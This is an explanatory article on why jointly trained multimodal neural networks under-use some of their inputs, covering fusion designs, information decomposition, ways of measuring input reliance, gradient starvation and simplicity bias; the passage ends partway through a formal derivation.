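# Why jointly trained neural networks ignore some of their inputs

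## How a network with several inputs is trained, and why it should use them all

A multimodal neural network takes more than one kind of data and produces a single output. A visual question answering system, for example, takes a picture and a question, and a video classifier may take the frames and the soundtrack. Engineers add inputs because each one should carry information the others lack. Yet such networks often finish training with a low error while making little use of one input, even when it holds information that would improve the predictions. This failure is called under-utilisation, and researchers are still working on it. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026) starts from the observation that jointly trained networks often do no better than a network using only the strongest input.

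### A classifier for video and sound

A classifier might receive a short clip and have to name the event in it, such as a dog barking or someone playing a guitar. The clip has two input streams, the frames and the soundtrack, which are also called modalities because they are distinct kinds of data. Each stream usually has its own encoder, a sub-network that turns raw pixels or audio into a vector of features. The point where the network combines the two streams is called the fusion.

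*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2024) classifies networks by the layer where their input streams join. In a network with *L* layers, early fusion joins the streams at the first layer, which leaves effectively no separate encoders. Late fusion joins them at layer *L*, just before the output, and intermediate fusion joins them anywhere in between. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) uses an intermediate design in which small modules connect the two branches at matching depths. Each module averages the feature maps in both branches, computes multipliers from the two averages, and uses them to rescale both branches. The soundtrack can therefore strengthen or weaken a visual feature well before the network makes a prediction.

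Late fusion is the most common choice, according to *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), and it is also the easiest to write down. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, take exactly this video-and-sound case. They place the two feature vectors end to end and multiply them by one weight matrix. Cutting that matrix into a video block and an audio block gives

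$$f(x) = W_v\,\varphi_v(x_v;\theta_v) + W_a\,\varphi_a(x_a;\theta_a) + b$$

Here $x_v$ and $x_a$ are the frames and the audio, $\varphi_v$ and $\varphi_a$ are the encoders with parameters $\theta_v$ and $\theta_a$, and $f(x)$ is a list of scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$. The loss on one clip with true class $y$ is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability.

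Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly computing the derivative of the average loss with respect to every parameter and moving each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Joint training uses this single loss to update both encoders and the shared output layer. A unimodal model is the same model with one of the two stream terms removed.

The chain rule shows what each encoder receives from the shared loss:

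$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\;W_v\;\frac{\partial \varphi_v}{\partial \theta_v} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\;W_a\;\frac{\partial \varphi_a}{\partial \theta_a}$$

The last two factors belong to one stream each. The first factor, the error signal, is the same in both lines. For cross-entropy it has a simple form, the predicted probability minus the correct answer:

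$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]$$

An untrained network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of about 0.1, so the error on that class is about −0.9. Suppose the video features alone then raise the probability to 0.95. The error is now −0.05, and the errors on the nine wrong classes have shrunk too, since their sum always has the same size as the true class's error. With other factors held equal, the audio encoder's gradient on this clip is about eighteen times smaller, even if the encoder has learned nothing, because the video features have already removed most of the error.

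Peng and colleagues point out that the error signal is nearly the only link between the two encoders' updates. Vo and colleagues write the same decomposition for any number of encoders and any differentiable output network. With a deeper output network, the middle factor can also depend on the other streams, so the separation above is specific to the linear case. The first factor is shared in every case.

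### Why another input should never hurt

Adding the soundtrack cannot make the best available classifier worse, because setting $W_a = 0$ in the formula removes the audio term and leaves exactly the video-only model. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) point out in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that the solutions open to a unimodal network are a subset of those open to the joint network, which can copy any of them by muting the other streams. So the lowest training loss the joint network can reach is at most the lowest that either unimodal model can reach.

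That is a statement about training loss, and new data are a separate matter. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, worked out when the advantage carries over. A larger set of inputs means a larger class of functions to choose from, which lowers the training loss but makes it easier to fit noise. Their rule of thumb, for a larger set of inputs $\mathcal{M}$ that contains a smaller set $\mathcal{N}$, is to prefer the larger one if

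$$\hat{L}_{\mathcal{N}} - \hat{L}_{\mathcal{M}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{C_{\mathcal{M}}/m} - \sqrt{C_{\mathcal{N}}/m}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the training loss measured from that of the true function, $C$ is the complexity of the function class and $m$ the number of training examples. As $m$ grows, the right-hand side goes to zero and the extra input wins.

Their experiment on emotion recognition fits this. With all 13,200 training examples, text, video and audio together gave 53.9% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for text alone. With a thousandth of the data (about thirteen examples, so the numbers are noisy), all three inputs gave 32%, while one of the two-input combinations gave 38%.

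So the claim that extra inputs "never hurt" holds only with enough data. It also assumes that training finds the best solution available, as Huang and colleagues state openly. The subset argument doesn't show that gradient descent will find that solution.

In practice, a jointly trained network often fails to make full use of its inputs. Wang and colleagues report that training fails to find even the muted solution. On Kinetics, a large collection of action videos, the best single-stream network beat every combination they trained jointly in the ordinary way. Peng and colleagues found a less visible version of the problem on VGGSound, a collection of clips of sounding events. Their joint model beat both unimodal models, but when they froze its two encoders and trained a new classifier on each, both did worse than encoders trained alone, with a larger gap for the visual one. The joint network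 had therefore extracted less from each stream than it could have.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the neglected stream contained.

### What a second input can add

Information theory has a vocabulary for this. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between an input $X$ and a label $Y$ is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that two sources jointly provide into parts. Redundant information ($R$) is available from either source. Unique information ($U$) is available from one source only. Synergistic information ($S$) appears only when both are present. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought the scheme to multimodal networks. For video and audio the parts obey

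$$I(X_v,X_a;Y) = R + U_v + U_a + S$$

$$I(X_a;Y) = R + U_a$$

$$I(X_a;Y\mid X_v) = U_a + S$$

The last line, which *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) lists among the consistency conditions, matters most here. Its left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the label once the video is known.

Four toy cases show how differently the parts can fall.

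- **Two copies.** The label is a fair coin flip, and each stream shows it in full.
- **Two partial clues.** The label names a vehicle, car or lorry, and also whether its horn is sounding, with all four combinations equally likely. The frames show only the vehicle and the soundtrack carries only the horn.
- **XOR.** Each stream carries an independent random bit, and the label is 1 when the bits differ. Either bit alone is worthless and the two together settle the label.
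- **AND.** As before, but the label is 1 only when both bits are 1.

| Case (values in bits) | Redundant | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergistic | What audio adds once video is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two partial clues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Synergy also occurs outside logic gates. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (Liang, 2024) gives the example of sarcasm, which a listener can detect from a mismatch between the speaker's words and tone of voice.

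The split is partly a matter of convention. As *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) notes, there are three equations for four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. The table follows Liang and colleagues' definition, in which redundancy and uniqueness depend only on how each stream relates to the label separately. Williams and Beer had defined redundancy as the least information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over outcomes. On the vehicle example, their measure yields one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, because each stream supplies one bit about every outcome, even though it is a different bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this measure does not fully capture what redundancy means, and the vehicle example illustrates why. The last column, which determines whether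 a model should use the audio, is the same under either definition because it is an ordinary Shannon quantity.

The lowest average cross-entropy any model can reach equals the uncertainty that remains about the label once its inputs are known. Adding audio to video lowers this minimum by exactly $I(X_a;Y\mid X_v)$. If this quantity is zero, a network loses nothing by ignoring the audio. If it is above zero and the audio does not improve the network's predictions, the network under-utilises the audio.

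$I(X_a;Y)$ measures how well the audio predicts the label by itself, so it can overstate or understate what the audio adds to the other input. In the two-copies case, the audio predicts the label perfectly but adds nothing, because the other input contains the same information. The XOR label can't be predicted without the audio, even though the audio alone gives no information about it.

A network can use all its inputs well without relying on them equally. There is no reason to expect the useful information to be split evenly between them, and *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) argues that a network can do better by relying less on the input stream whose predictions vary more.

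An important qualification is that conditional mutual information depends on the distribution of the data. A soundtrack that repeats what the video shows adds no information while the camera works. But if the lens is dark in a later clip, only the soundtrack still carries that information, and the network never learned to use it.

### Why the failure is silent

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) gives what is probably the best-known example. In a set of questions about pictures, most of the bananas are yellow, so a model can answer "what colour is the banana?" from the words alone and be right most of the time. This is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails in some of the conditions where people want to use the model. Training loss falls as it should, and test accuracy looks respectable because test questions usually come from the same source as training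 questions, with the same surplus of yellow bananas. The problem shows only when the test set has a different mix of answers. Cadene and colleagues describe how accuracy then usually drops sharply.

The problem in the VGGSound result is also easy to miss, but for a different reason, and it doesn't involve a shift in the data. The joint model scored higher than both unimodal models, so an engineer comparing the three would have concluded that fusion had worked. Training logs don't show the score the network could have reached if it had fully learned both streams.

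### The names

The literature has several names for all this, and authors often treat them as interchangeable. They overlap, but their definitions pick out different things.

Cadene and colleagues use *unimodal bias* to mean relying on regularities between one input and the answer without considering the other input. Zhang and colleagues redefine it as learning from different inputs at different times during joint training. By their definition, a network can be biased for a while and still end up using all its inputs.

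Wu and colleagues' *greedy learning* hypothesis is that a network ignores some inputs because it comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn the others.

The term *modality competition* comes from *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which proved that only some of the encoders in a simplified late-fusion network learn good features. In their account, these are the encoders whose inputs happen to correlate better with their random starting weights, so chance plays a part that it does not play in the greedy explanation.

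Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, use the term *modality laziness* for their finding that jointly trained encoders do worse than encoders trained alone when tested with a simple classifier on their frozen features. On VGGSound, the visual encoder reached 15.6% accuracy after plain joint training and 23.2% when trained alone. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025), a survey, instead uses the term *multimodal imbalance* for cases where some inputs dominate the model's behaviour.

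A network can predict well even when its encoders are lazy in Du's sense. Both VGGSound encoders were lazy, but the joint model still gained from having the two. In the two-copies case, an audio encoder that learned nothing would also count as lazy, yet the network's predictions would be as good as possible on data like the training data.

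## How to tell whether a trained model uses an input

It is easy to confuse two questions about a trained network: whether its output depends on an input, and whether that input holds information that would improve the output. An engineer can answer the first by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. The second requires comparison with another model. Under-utilisation involves both questions, so no single test can establish it.

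### Blanking an input

The simplest test is to remove an input and measure how far accuracy falls. The network still needs a value in that slot, so the tester fills it with zeros, a grey image or silence.

Setting an input to zero can give a misleading measure of how much a model uses it, because the model was usually never trained on zeroed inputs. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text and captioned images, then tested them on questions about pictures with eight candidate answers each. With the image features set to zero, three copies of one design that differed only in random seed scored 18.9%, 42.7% and 43.8%. A test of the first copy alone would probably have suggested that the design relies heavily on the image. But when the researchers supplied features from the wrong picture instead, accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 5.6 points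 in each of their twelve main models. On captions, three of their four designs predicted the text worse with zeroed features than with features from the wrong picture. Missing information can't easily explain this, since zeroed features, unlike a wrong picture, contain nothing misleading.

So a large drop in performance after blanking a stream is ambiguous. A small drop is better evidence, because a network that barely reacts even to an input as strange as a blank one probably makes little use of that stream.

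### The conditional utilization rate

Wu and colleagues blank inputs inside the network. Each input to their network has its own branch with its own prediction, and the branches influence each other only through fusion modules that rescale their features. To isolate the colour-video branch of a gesture recogniser, they leave the colour signal unchanged and replace the depth camera's signal in every fusion module with its average over the training set. That average is the same for every clip, so it carries no information about any particular clip. The colour branch then predicts from colour alone, with its weights unchanged.

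The conditional utilization rate is the share of accuracy the branch loses:

$$u(\text{depth}\mid\text{colour}) = \frac{A(f_{\text{colour}}) - A(f'_{\text{colour}})}{A(f_{\text{colour}})}$$

Here $A(f_{\text{colour}})$ is the colour branch's test accuracy with the fusion modules working normally, and $A(f'_{\text{colour}})$ is its accuracy after the cut. Swapping the roles of the two streams gives $u(\text{colour}\mid\text{depth})$.

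For one network trained to recognise 25 hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% without information from colour. Some of the 63% may come from the unusual averaged signal rather than the missing depth information, but the averaged signal less easily explains the 0.01.

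A difference between the two rates doesn't show that the network wasted information, because the rates only measure reliance. A network given two identical copies of one input, for example, can rely entirely on one copy and lose nothing. Wu and colleagues trained networks on such copies as a control. Over many training runs, the differences between the rates were spread symmetrically around zero, so neither copy was consistently favored. With different inputs, the average difference was about 0.4 for gestures and 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects, which fits their greedy-learning hypothesis.

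### Shuffling an input across examples

Shuffling avoids the blank. The tester gives each example the soundtrack of some other example, leaving its frames and its label alone. Every soundtrack is then a real one, and only the pairing is wrong. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned this into a standard measure:

$$P(M) = \frac{\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{M\ \text{shuffled}}}{Z}$$

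The accuracies are averages over the test set, with several random shuffles per example. $Z$ makes scores comparable. It can be either the model's own accuracy or the room for improvement over always guessing the most common answer, which is one minus the accuracy of that guess.

Models can rank differently depending on what the drop in accuracy is divided by. LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on pictures with text, answered 69.0% of a set of questions about images correctly, and 36.5% when the images were shuffled. LMH, a model designed to avoid guessing from the question alone, fell from 54.3% to 27.9%. Dividing each drop by the room for improvement gives an image score of 47% for LXMERT and 39% for LMH. Dividing by each model's own accuracy instead gives 47% and 49%, which puts LMH slightly ahead.

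Gat and colleagues also checked that the score describes the model and not just the data. They built a task whose label depends on the sign of a product of two hidden numbers, one in each of two streams. As in the XOR case, neither stream predicts the label alone. A small neural network solved the task perfectly and lost about 50 points of accuracy when they shuffled either stream. Logistic regression, which can't represent a product, stayed at chance accuracy on the same data, and its score was about zero.

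A model can score well above chance without using one of its inputs. In *MERIT*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) studied models that receive a listener's EEG and the speech of four people talking at once, and have to pick the one the listener is attending to. An existing model reached 49.9% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, but shuffling the EEG changed none of its decisions. It could pick the attended voice from the audio alone, because an earlier volume adjustment had clipped that voice's peaks. Alavi and Williamson point out that shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, since it also breaks the link between the audio and the answer.

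They counted changed decisions as well as lost accuracy, which is good practice because a stream can correct some answers and spoil as many others, leaving accuracy unchanged even though the model is using it. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) attributes inconsistent findings across studies to dependence on accuracy, and calls for measures that don't involve it.

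The other weakness of shuffling is that it creates mismatched pairs. Footage of a guitarist with the sound of a barking dog may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate, and part of the drop may come from that extrapolation. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raised this objection for tabular data and argued that measuring a variable's importance requires at least one more model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose several replacements in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, including a conditional version of the test that preserves the relation between the inputs.

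Ordinary shuffling tests whether the network relies on a stream, while a conditional test measures whether the stream adds anything to the others. Suppose two streams are exact copies and the network reads only the second. Shuffling the second stream ruins the network's predictions. In a conditional test, the replacement has to agree with the first stream, so it is the same copy again and performance doesn't drop. *SHAPE* (2022) raises a related objection, that the perceptual score partly measures how correlated the streams are in the dataset. It therefore scores swaps within a class and swaps between classes separately.

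### Sharing the credit among several inputs

With three or more streams, shuffling them one at a time can fail to show that a network relies on them. For example, suppose a network receives three copies of a coin flip and predicts the flip by outputting the majority value. Shuffling any one copy doesn't change its accuracy, because the other two still form a correct majority. Shuffling all three independently lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

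The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this. The tester measures accuracy for every combination of intact and shuffled streams. A stream's Shapley value is the accuracy gained by restoring it, averaged over all the orders in which the streams could be restored. The values sum to the total drop in accuracy from shuffling every stream, and in the coin example each copy gets a third of the 50 points.

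This changed Alavi and Williamson's conclusion. Their EEG-only decoder reached 69% accuracy, and the EEG accounted for 40 points of that. Adding eye tracking, head motion and two kinds of scene video raised accuracy to 82%, but the EEG's contribution fell to 22 points. Shuffling all the recorded streams together would have suggested the opposite, because the combined drop in accuracy grew from 40 points to 54. The difference matters for a hearing aid because gaze shows where someone is looking, and people often listen to someone they aren't looking at.

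Credit can also be negative. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which corrupts streams instead of shuffling them, audio had a negative value for several models, including Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. On average, those models answered less accurately with clean audio than with corrupted audio, so they were certainly using the audio.

All of these values describe one fixed network. *Lluna* (2026) states that its Shapley values measure how much its model uses each input, not what would happen after retraining without it.

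### Comparing with separately trained models

Retraining shows how much an input can contribute to a model's predictions. Researchers usually compare the joint model with a unimodal model for each stream and an ensemble that averages the unimodal models' predictions.

Suppose a joint model of streams A and B scores 81%. It scores 80% with stream B shuffled, and an ensemble of two separately trained models scores 88%. These numbers, like the rest of the table, are invented.

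| Joint model | Joint model, B shuffled | Ensemble | What the numbers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 80% | 88% | Little reliance on B, and useful information left unused |
| 81% | 80% | 81% | Little reliance on B, and no sign that more would help |
| 81% | 55% | 88% | Heavy reliance on B, and useful information left unused |

Comparing the 81% with the 80% shows that the model relies little on B, but the 88% is needed to show that it leaves information unused. An engineer with only the first two numbers couldn't tell the top row from the middle one, where B may just repeat A.

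The ensemble's 88% doesn't show which stream the joint model neglected, though. If the model trained on A alone scores 80%, the extra information probably came from B. If it already scores 88%, the joint model has failed to learn A properly, and B may be irrelevant. Averaging two networks also tends to help even when both see the same data, so a fairer baseline is an ensemble of two A-only models with different random seeds. An ensemble also can't find information that exists only in the combination of A and B. On XOR, both unimodal models and their average score at chance, so the middle row is not an upper limit on what a joint model could learn.

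A high score from a model trained on one input doesn't show that a model trained on all the inputs ignores the others. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 70%, far above chance. Results like this had led researchers to suspect that models trained on both also ignore the premise. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that simple models had answered correctly, most of which probably contained wording that gave away the answer, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored premises would have given the same answers as before. The model trained on both, which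 scored 91% on the ordinary test, got 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six kinds of change. For the sixth, changing "neither" to "implies", it got only 42% right.

The hypothesis-only score showed that a model could often do without the premise, but not that the full model did so. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the exercise on more tasks and found that some full models do ignore part of their input, depending on the task and the data, so each case has to be checked. Gat and colleagues found an example on SocialIQ, where a model judges whether a proposed answer about a video is correct. A model trained on the answers alone scored 68.7%, slightly more than the full model's 67.4%. Shuffling the videos lowered the full model's score by only 3 points, which shows that it made little use of them.

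### Removing the interactions between inputs

Shuffling a stream shows whether a network uses it, but not whether the network combines it with other streams, as detecting sarcasm requires. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) devised a direct test for such combinations, called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). Researchers used to argue that a flexible model must have learned them if it beat a simple one.

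EMAP replaces a network's scores with the closest scores that a sum of a text-only part and an image-only part could produce. For $N$ examples with texts $t_i$ and images $v_i$, the tester runs the network on all $N^2$ pairings and computes

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The additive approximation to the network's score for a text and an image is the text's average score over all images, plus the image's average score over all texts, minus the overall average. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive function comes closer to the network's scores in squared error over all text-image pairings.

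XOR shows what the projection removes. Suppose a network outputs +1 when two bits differ and −1 when they match. For either value of one bit, the output averages to zero over the other. All three terms of the projection are therefore zero, so the projected network outputs zero for every pair of bits. Hessel and Lee got a similar result on synthetic data that required an interaction, where projection reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99% to 54%, close to chance. On a set of visual questions balanced to require both inputs, it reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%.

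EMAP barely lowered scores on six of seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In one sentiment task, a linear model scored 76.1% and a more flexible one scored 80.9%. The flexible model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed the interactions, so almost all of its advantage came from making better use of each stream separately.

An unchanged score after EMAP doesn't mean that the network ignores an input. The late-fusion classifier for video and sound is already a sum of two parts, so EMAP leaves it unchanged no matter how much it uses the soundtrack. EMAP also relies on mismatched pairs, so the worry about extrapolation applies to it too. An unchanged score also doesn't show that the task requires no interactions between inputs. Hessel and Lee suggest that their models may have had too little data to learn the interactions,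 or unimodal parts too weak to expose them.

### Probing the encoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on an encoder's frozen features. If it can predict the label from the audio features, the audio encoder has learned something relevant. Vo and colleagues train probes alongside the network and use their accuracy to guide training, with a stop-gradient that keeps the probes' gradients from reaching the encoders. They call the difference between the best and worst probe accuracy the "utilization gap". The name is a little misleading because, as they note, a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how much weight the fusion layers give to that input's features. A network can have an excellent audio encoder and still ignore its features when making predictions.

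Information that a probe can detect may therefore play no part in the output. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and selected 83 cases where one vision-language model hardly reacted. On those cases, probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean pictures 72% to 79% of the time, yet the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This is suggestive, but Zhang had selected the cases for a weak reaction, and detecting a blur is easier than working out the answer from the picture.

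*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probes two Qwen models for the correct answer itself, using pictures in which the true number of objects differs from the familiar one. Among the cases where the models gave the familiar number, a probe partway through the network assigned the true count a probability above one half in 50% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. In these cases, the correct answer was available inside the network, but later layers came to favour the wrong one. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, so they may have computed part of the answer themselves.

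Probes can also miss information that the model does use. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts on which a vision-language model was right at least 93% of the time, while none of three probing methods got above 67%. Three of the concepts concerned a part of a person, such as the hair or the face, which takes up a small patch of the image. The probes read an average over the whole object, which probably diluted details that the model could still pick out.

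## How learning one feature slows the learning of others

A network can come to ignore an input partly because the error signal shrinks during training. In the video-and-sound classifier, confident predictions from the video left the audio encoder with a much smaller gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It can occur between any two features, meaning properties of the input that help to predict the label. The features can belong to different input streams or to the same one, like the colour and shape of an object in a photograph.

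### The shrinking error signal

The effect is easiest to calculate with two classes. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the network output one score $f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and its derivative are

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}) \qquad\qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

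The fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. In a linear classifier $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two weights by

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\,\frac{y\,x_1}{1+e^{m}} \qquad\qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,\frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both steps contain the same fraction, and it falls quickly as the margin grows.

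| Margin | Error signal | Reduction since margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 75 times |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 11,000 times |

If the first feature alone raises the margin from 0 to 5, the second weight changes about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

Longer training makes up for this only slowly. At a large margin $m$, the error signal is close to $e^{-m}$, so the margin grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a margin of 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps as reaching 5.

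The error signal stays large on examples that the first feature gets wrong (0.993 at a margin of −5). The network can therefore still learn a second feature from these examples, if there are enough of them and it doesn't just memorise them.

### Cats, dogs and brightness

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They made every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker, and trained a standard deep network on the result. It classified 100% of the training pictures correctly, and 100% of test pictures altered in the same way. On the untouched test pictures it scored 43.2%, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers, ears and outlines were all still present in the training pictures, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues concluded that the network used brightness and nothing else. (The scores don't quite prove that. The network might have learned a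 little about shape, too little to outweigh brightness.)

They attributed the result to frequency, because every picture carried the brightness cue and far fewer carried any particular detail of an animal. Their theorem covers a simplified version. Every example of a class contains feature 1, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network gives examples with feature 1 alone a probability of $1-\delta$. At that point, its probability for an example with feature 2 alone is at most

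$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

If feature 2 occurs in a tenth of the examples and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%. If it occurs in a hundredth, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance, although the feature identifies the class perfectly. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the classes are linearly separable and that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class.

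Much of this gap would exist without starvation. A feature that occurs in a tenth of the examples produces a tenth of the updates, and that alone gives the bound. Starvation widens the gap because feature 2 appears only alongside feature 1, in examples where the margin is already higher.

The photographs don't isolate frequency either. Brightness was also a perfect predictor, and a network can compute it by averaging pixels.

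### Predictive, easy to learn, frequent

A feature can have any one of these properties without the others. For the video-and-sound classifier, a broadcaster's logo that appears in 1% of the guitar clips and nowhere else would be perfectly predictive and easy to detect, but rare. The position of the guitarist's fingers would be frequent and predictive, but hard to extract from pixels.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a harder but more predictive one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. One half contained a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a feature that requires an XOR computation. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the linear feature when that feature matched only 80% of the time. The training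 set had only 256 examples, so the result may partly reflect how much data the XOR rule needs.

Their experiments with pictures suggest that networks rely more on whichever feature is easiest to recover before training. When colour and shape both determined the label, networks relied more on colour, and when shape and texture did, they relied more on shape. A linear classifier reading the features of an untrained network could already recover colour best, then shape, then texture. With colour available, training even reduced how much useful information about shape could be recovered from one network's middle layers, though they seldom lost it completely.

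In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a feature's *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it, separately from how well it predicts the label. They raised availability by, for example, multiplying the feature by a larger number or, in pictures, enlarging the object that carried it. ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to rely on the larger object even when the smaller one predicted the label better. The two properties may be harder to separate outside such experiments, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label.

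Many shortcuts are features of this kind, easy to extract and reliable enough on the training data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with the term *shortcut learning* for deep networks' tendency to exploit them. Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a network that has found a shortcut often doesn't learn other features. In the cats-and-dogs case, learning brightness was harmful only because the network didn't also learn to recognize the animals.

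### Simplicity bias

A preference for simple rules often helps a network to generalise, so researchers had mostly considered it beneficial. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong this preference can be. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature's positive values mean one class and its negative values the other, and six if the values alternate between the classes in seven bands.

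Each image in one experiment had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small colour photograph. The first class paired a zero with a car, and the second paired a one with a truck. Four image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs across examples had essentially no effect on their outputs. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four designs scored 95.4% when trained to tell the cars from the trucks. But as in the two-copies case, ignoring them did not reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

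In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined one simple feature, which could give at most 95% accuracy, with many seven-band features that each determined the label completely. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy on new data, so they had enough data to learn those features. Adding the simple feature lowered accuracy to 94–95%, and shuffling that feature reduced accuracy to chance, which shows that the networks weren't using the banded features.

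The networks' training accuracy was 98% to nearly 100%, higher than the simple feature alone allows. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, which removed the error signal that might have taught them the banded features. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) draws a similar lesson from later theory, that success on the training data, learning the signal and fitting noise do not necessarily progress together.

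Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer relies almost wholly on the simpler of two perfectly predictive features. Their proof uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The error signal under this loss is constant up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond it, so starvation is abrupt rather than gradual as it is under the logistic loss. Most of this evidence comes from artificial data, because researchers can specify its features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticize this reliance on artificial data in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and give a general definition of simplicity bias, though only for networks with one hidden layer.

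### A formal account

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the 2018 idea mathematically. They assume a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights throughout training (the neural tangent kernel regime). They also assume two classes and weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights $\theta$, and they analyse two features at a time.

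Their features are directions in a matrix and needn't correspond to anything with a name, like colour. Let $\Phi$ hold the derivative of every example's output with respect to every weight, and let $Y$ be a diagonal matrix of the labels. The singular value decomposition $Y\Phi = USV^{\top}$ splits this table into independent patterns. Each pattern is a feature, its singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength, and $U$ records how much of each feature each example contains. The network's response to feature $j$ is a weighted sum of its margins, $z_j = \sum_i U_{ij}\,y_i f(x_i)$. By definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

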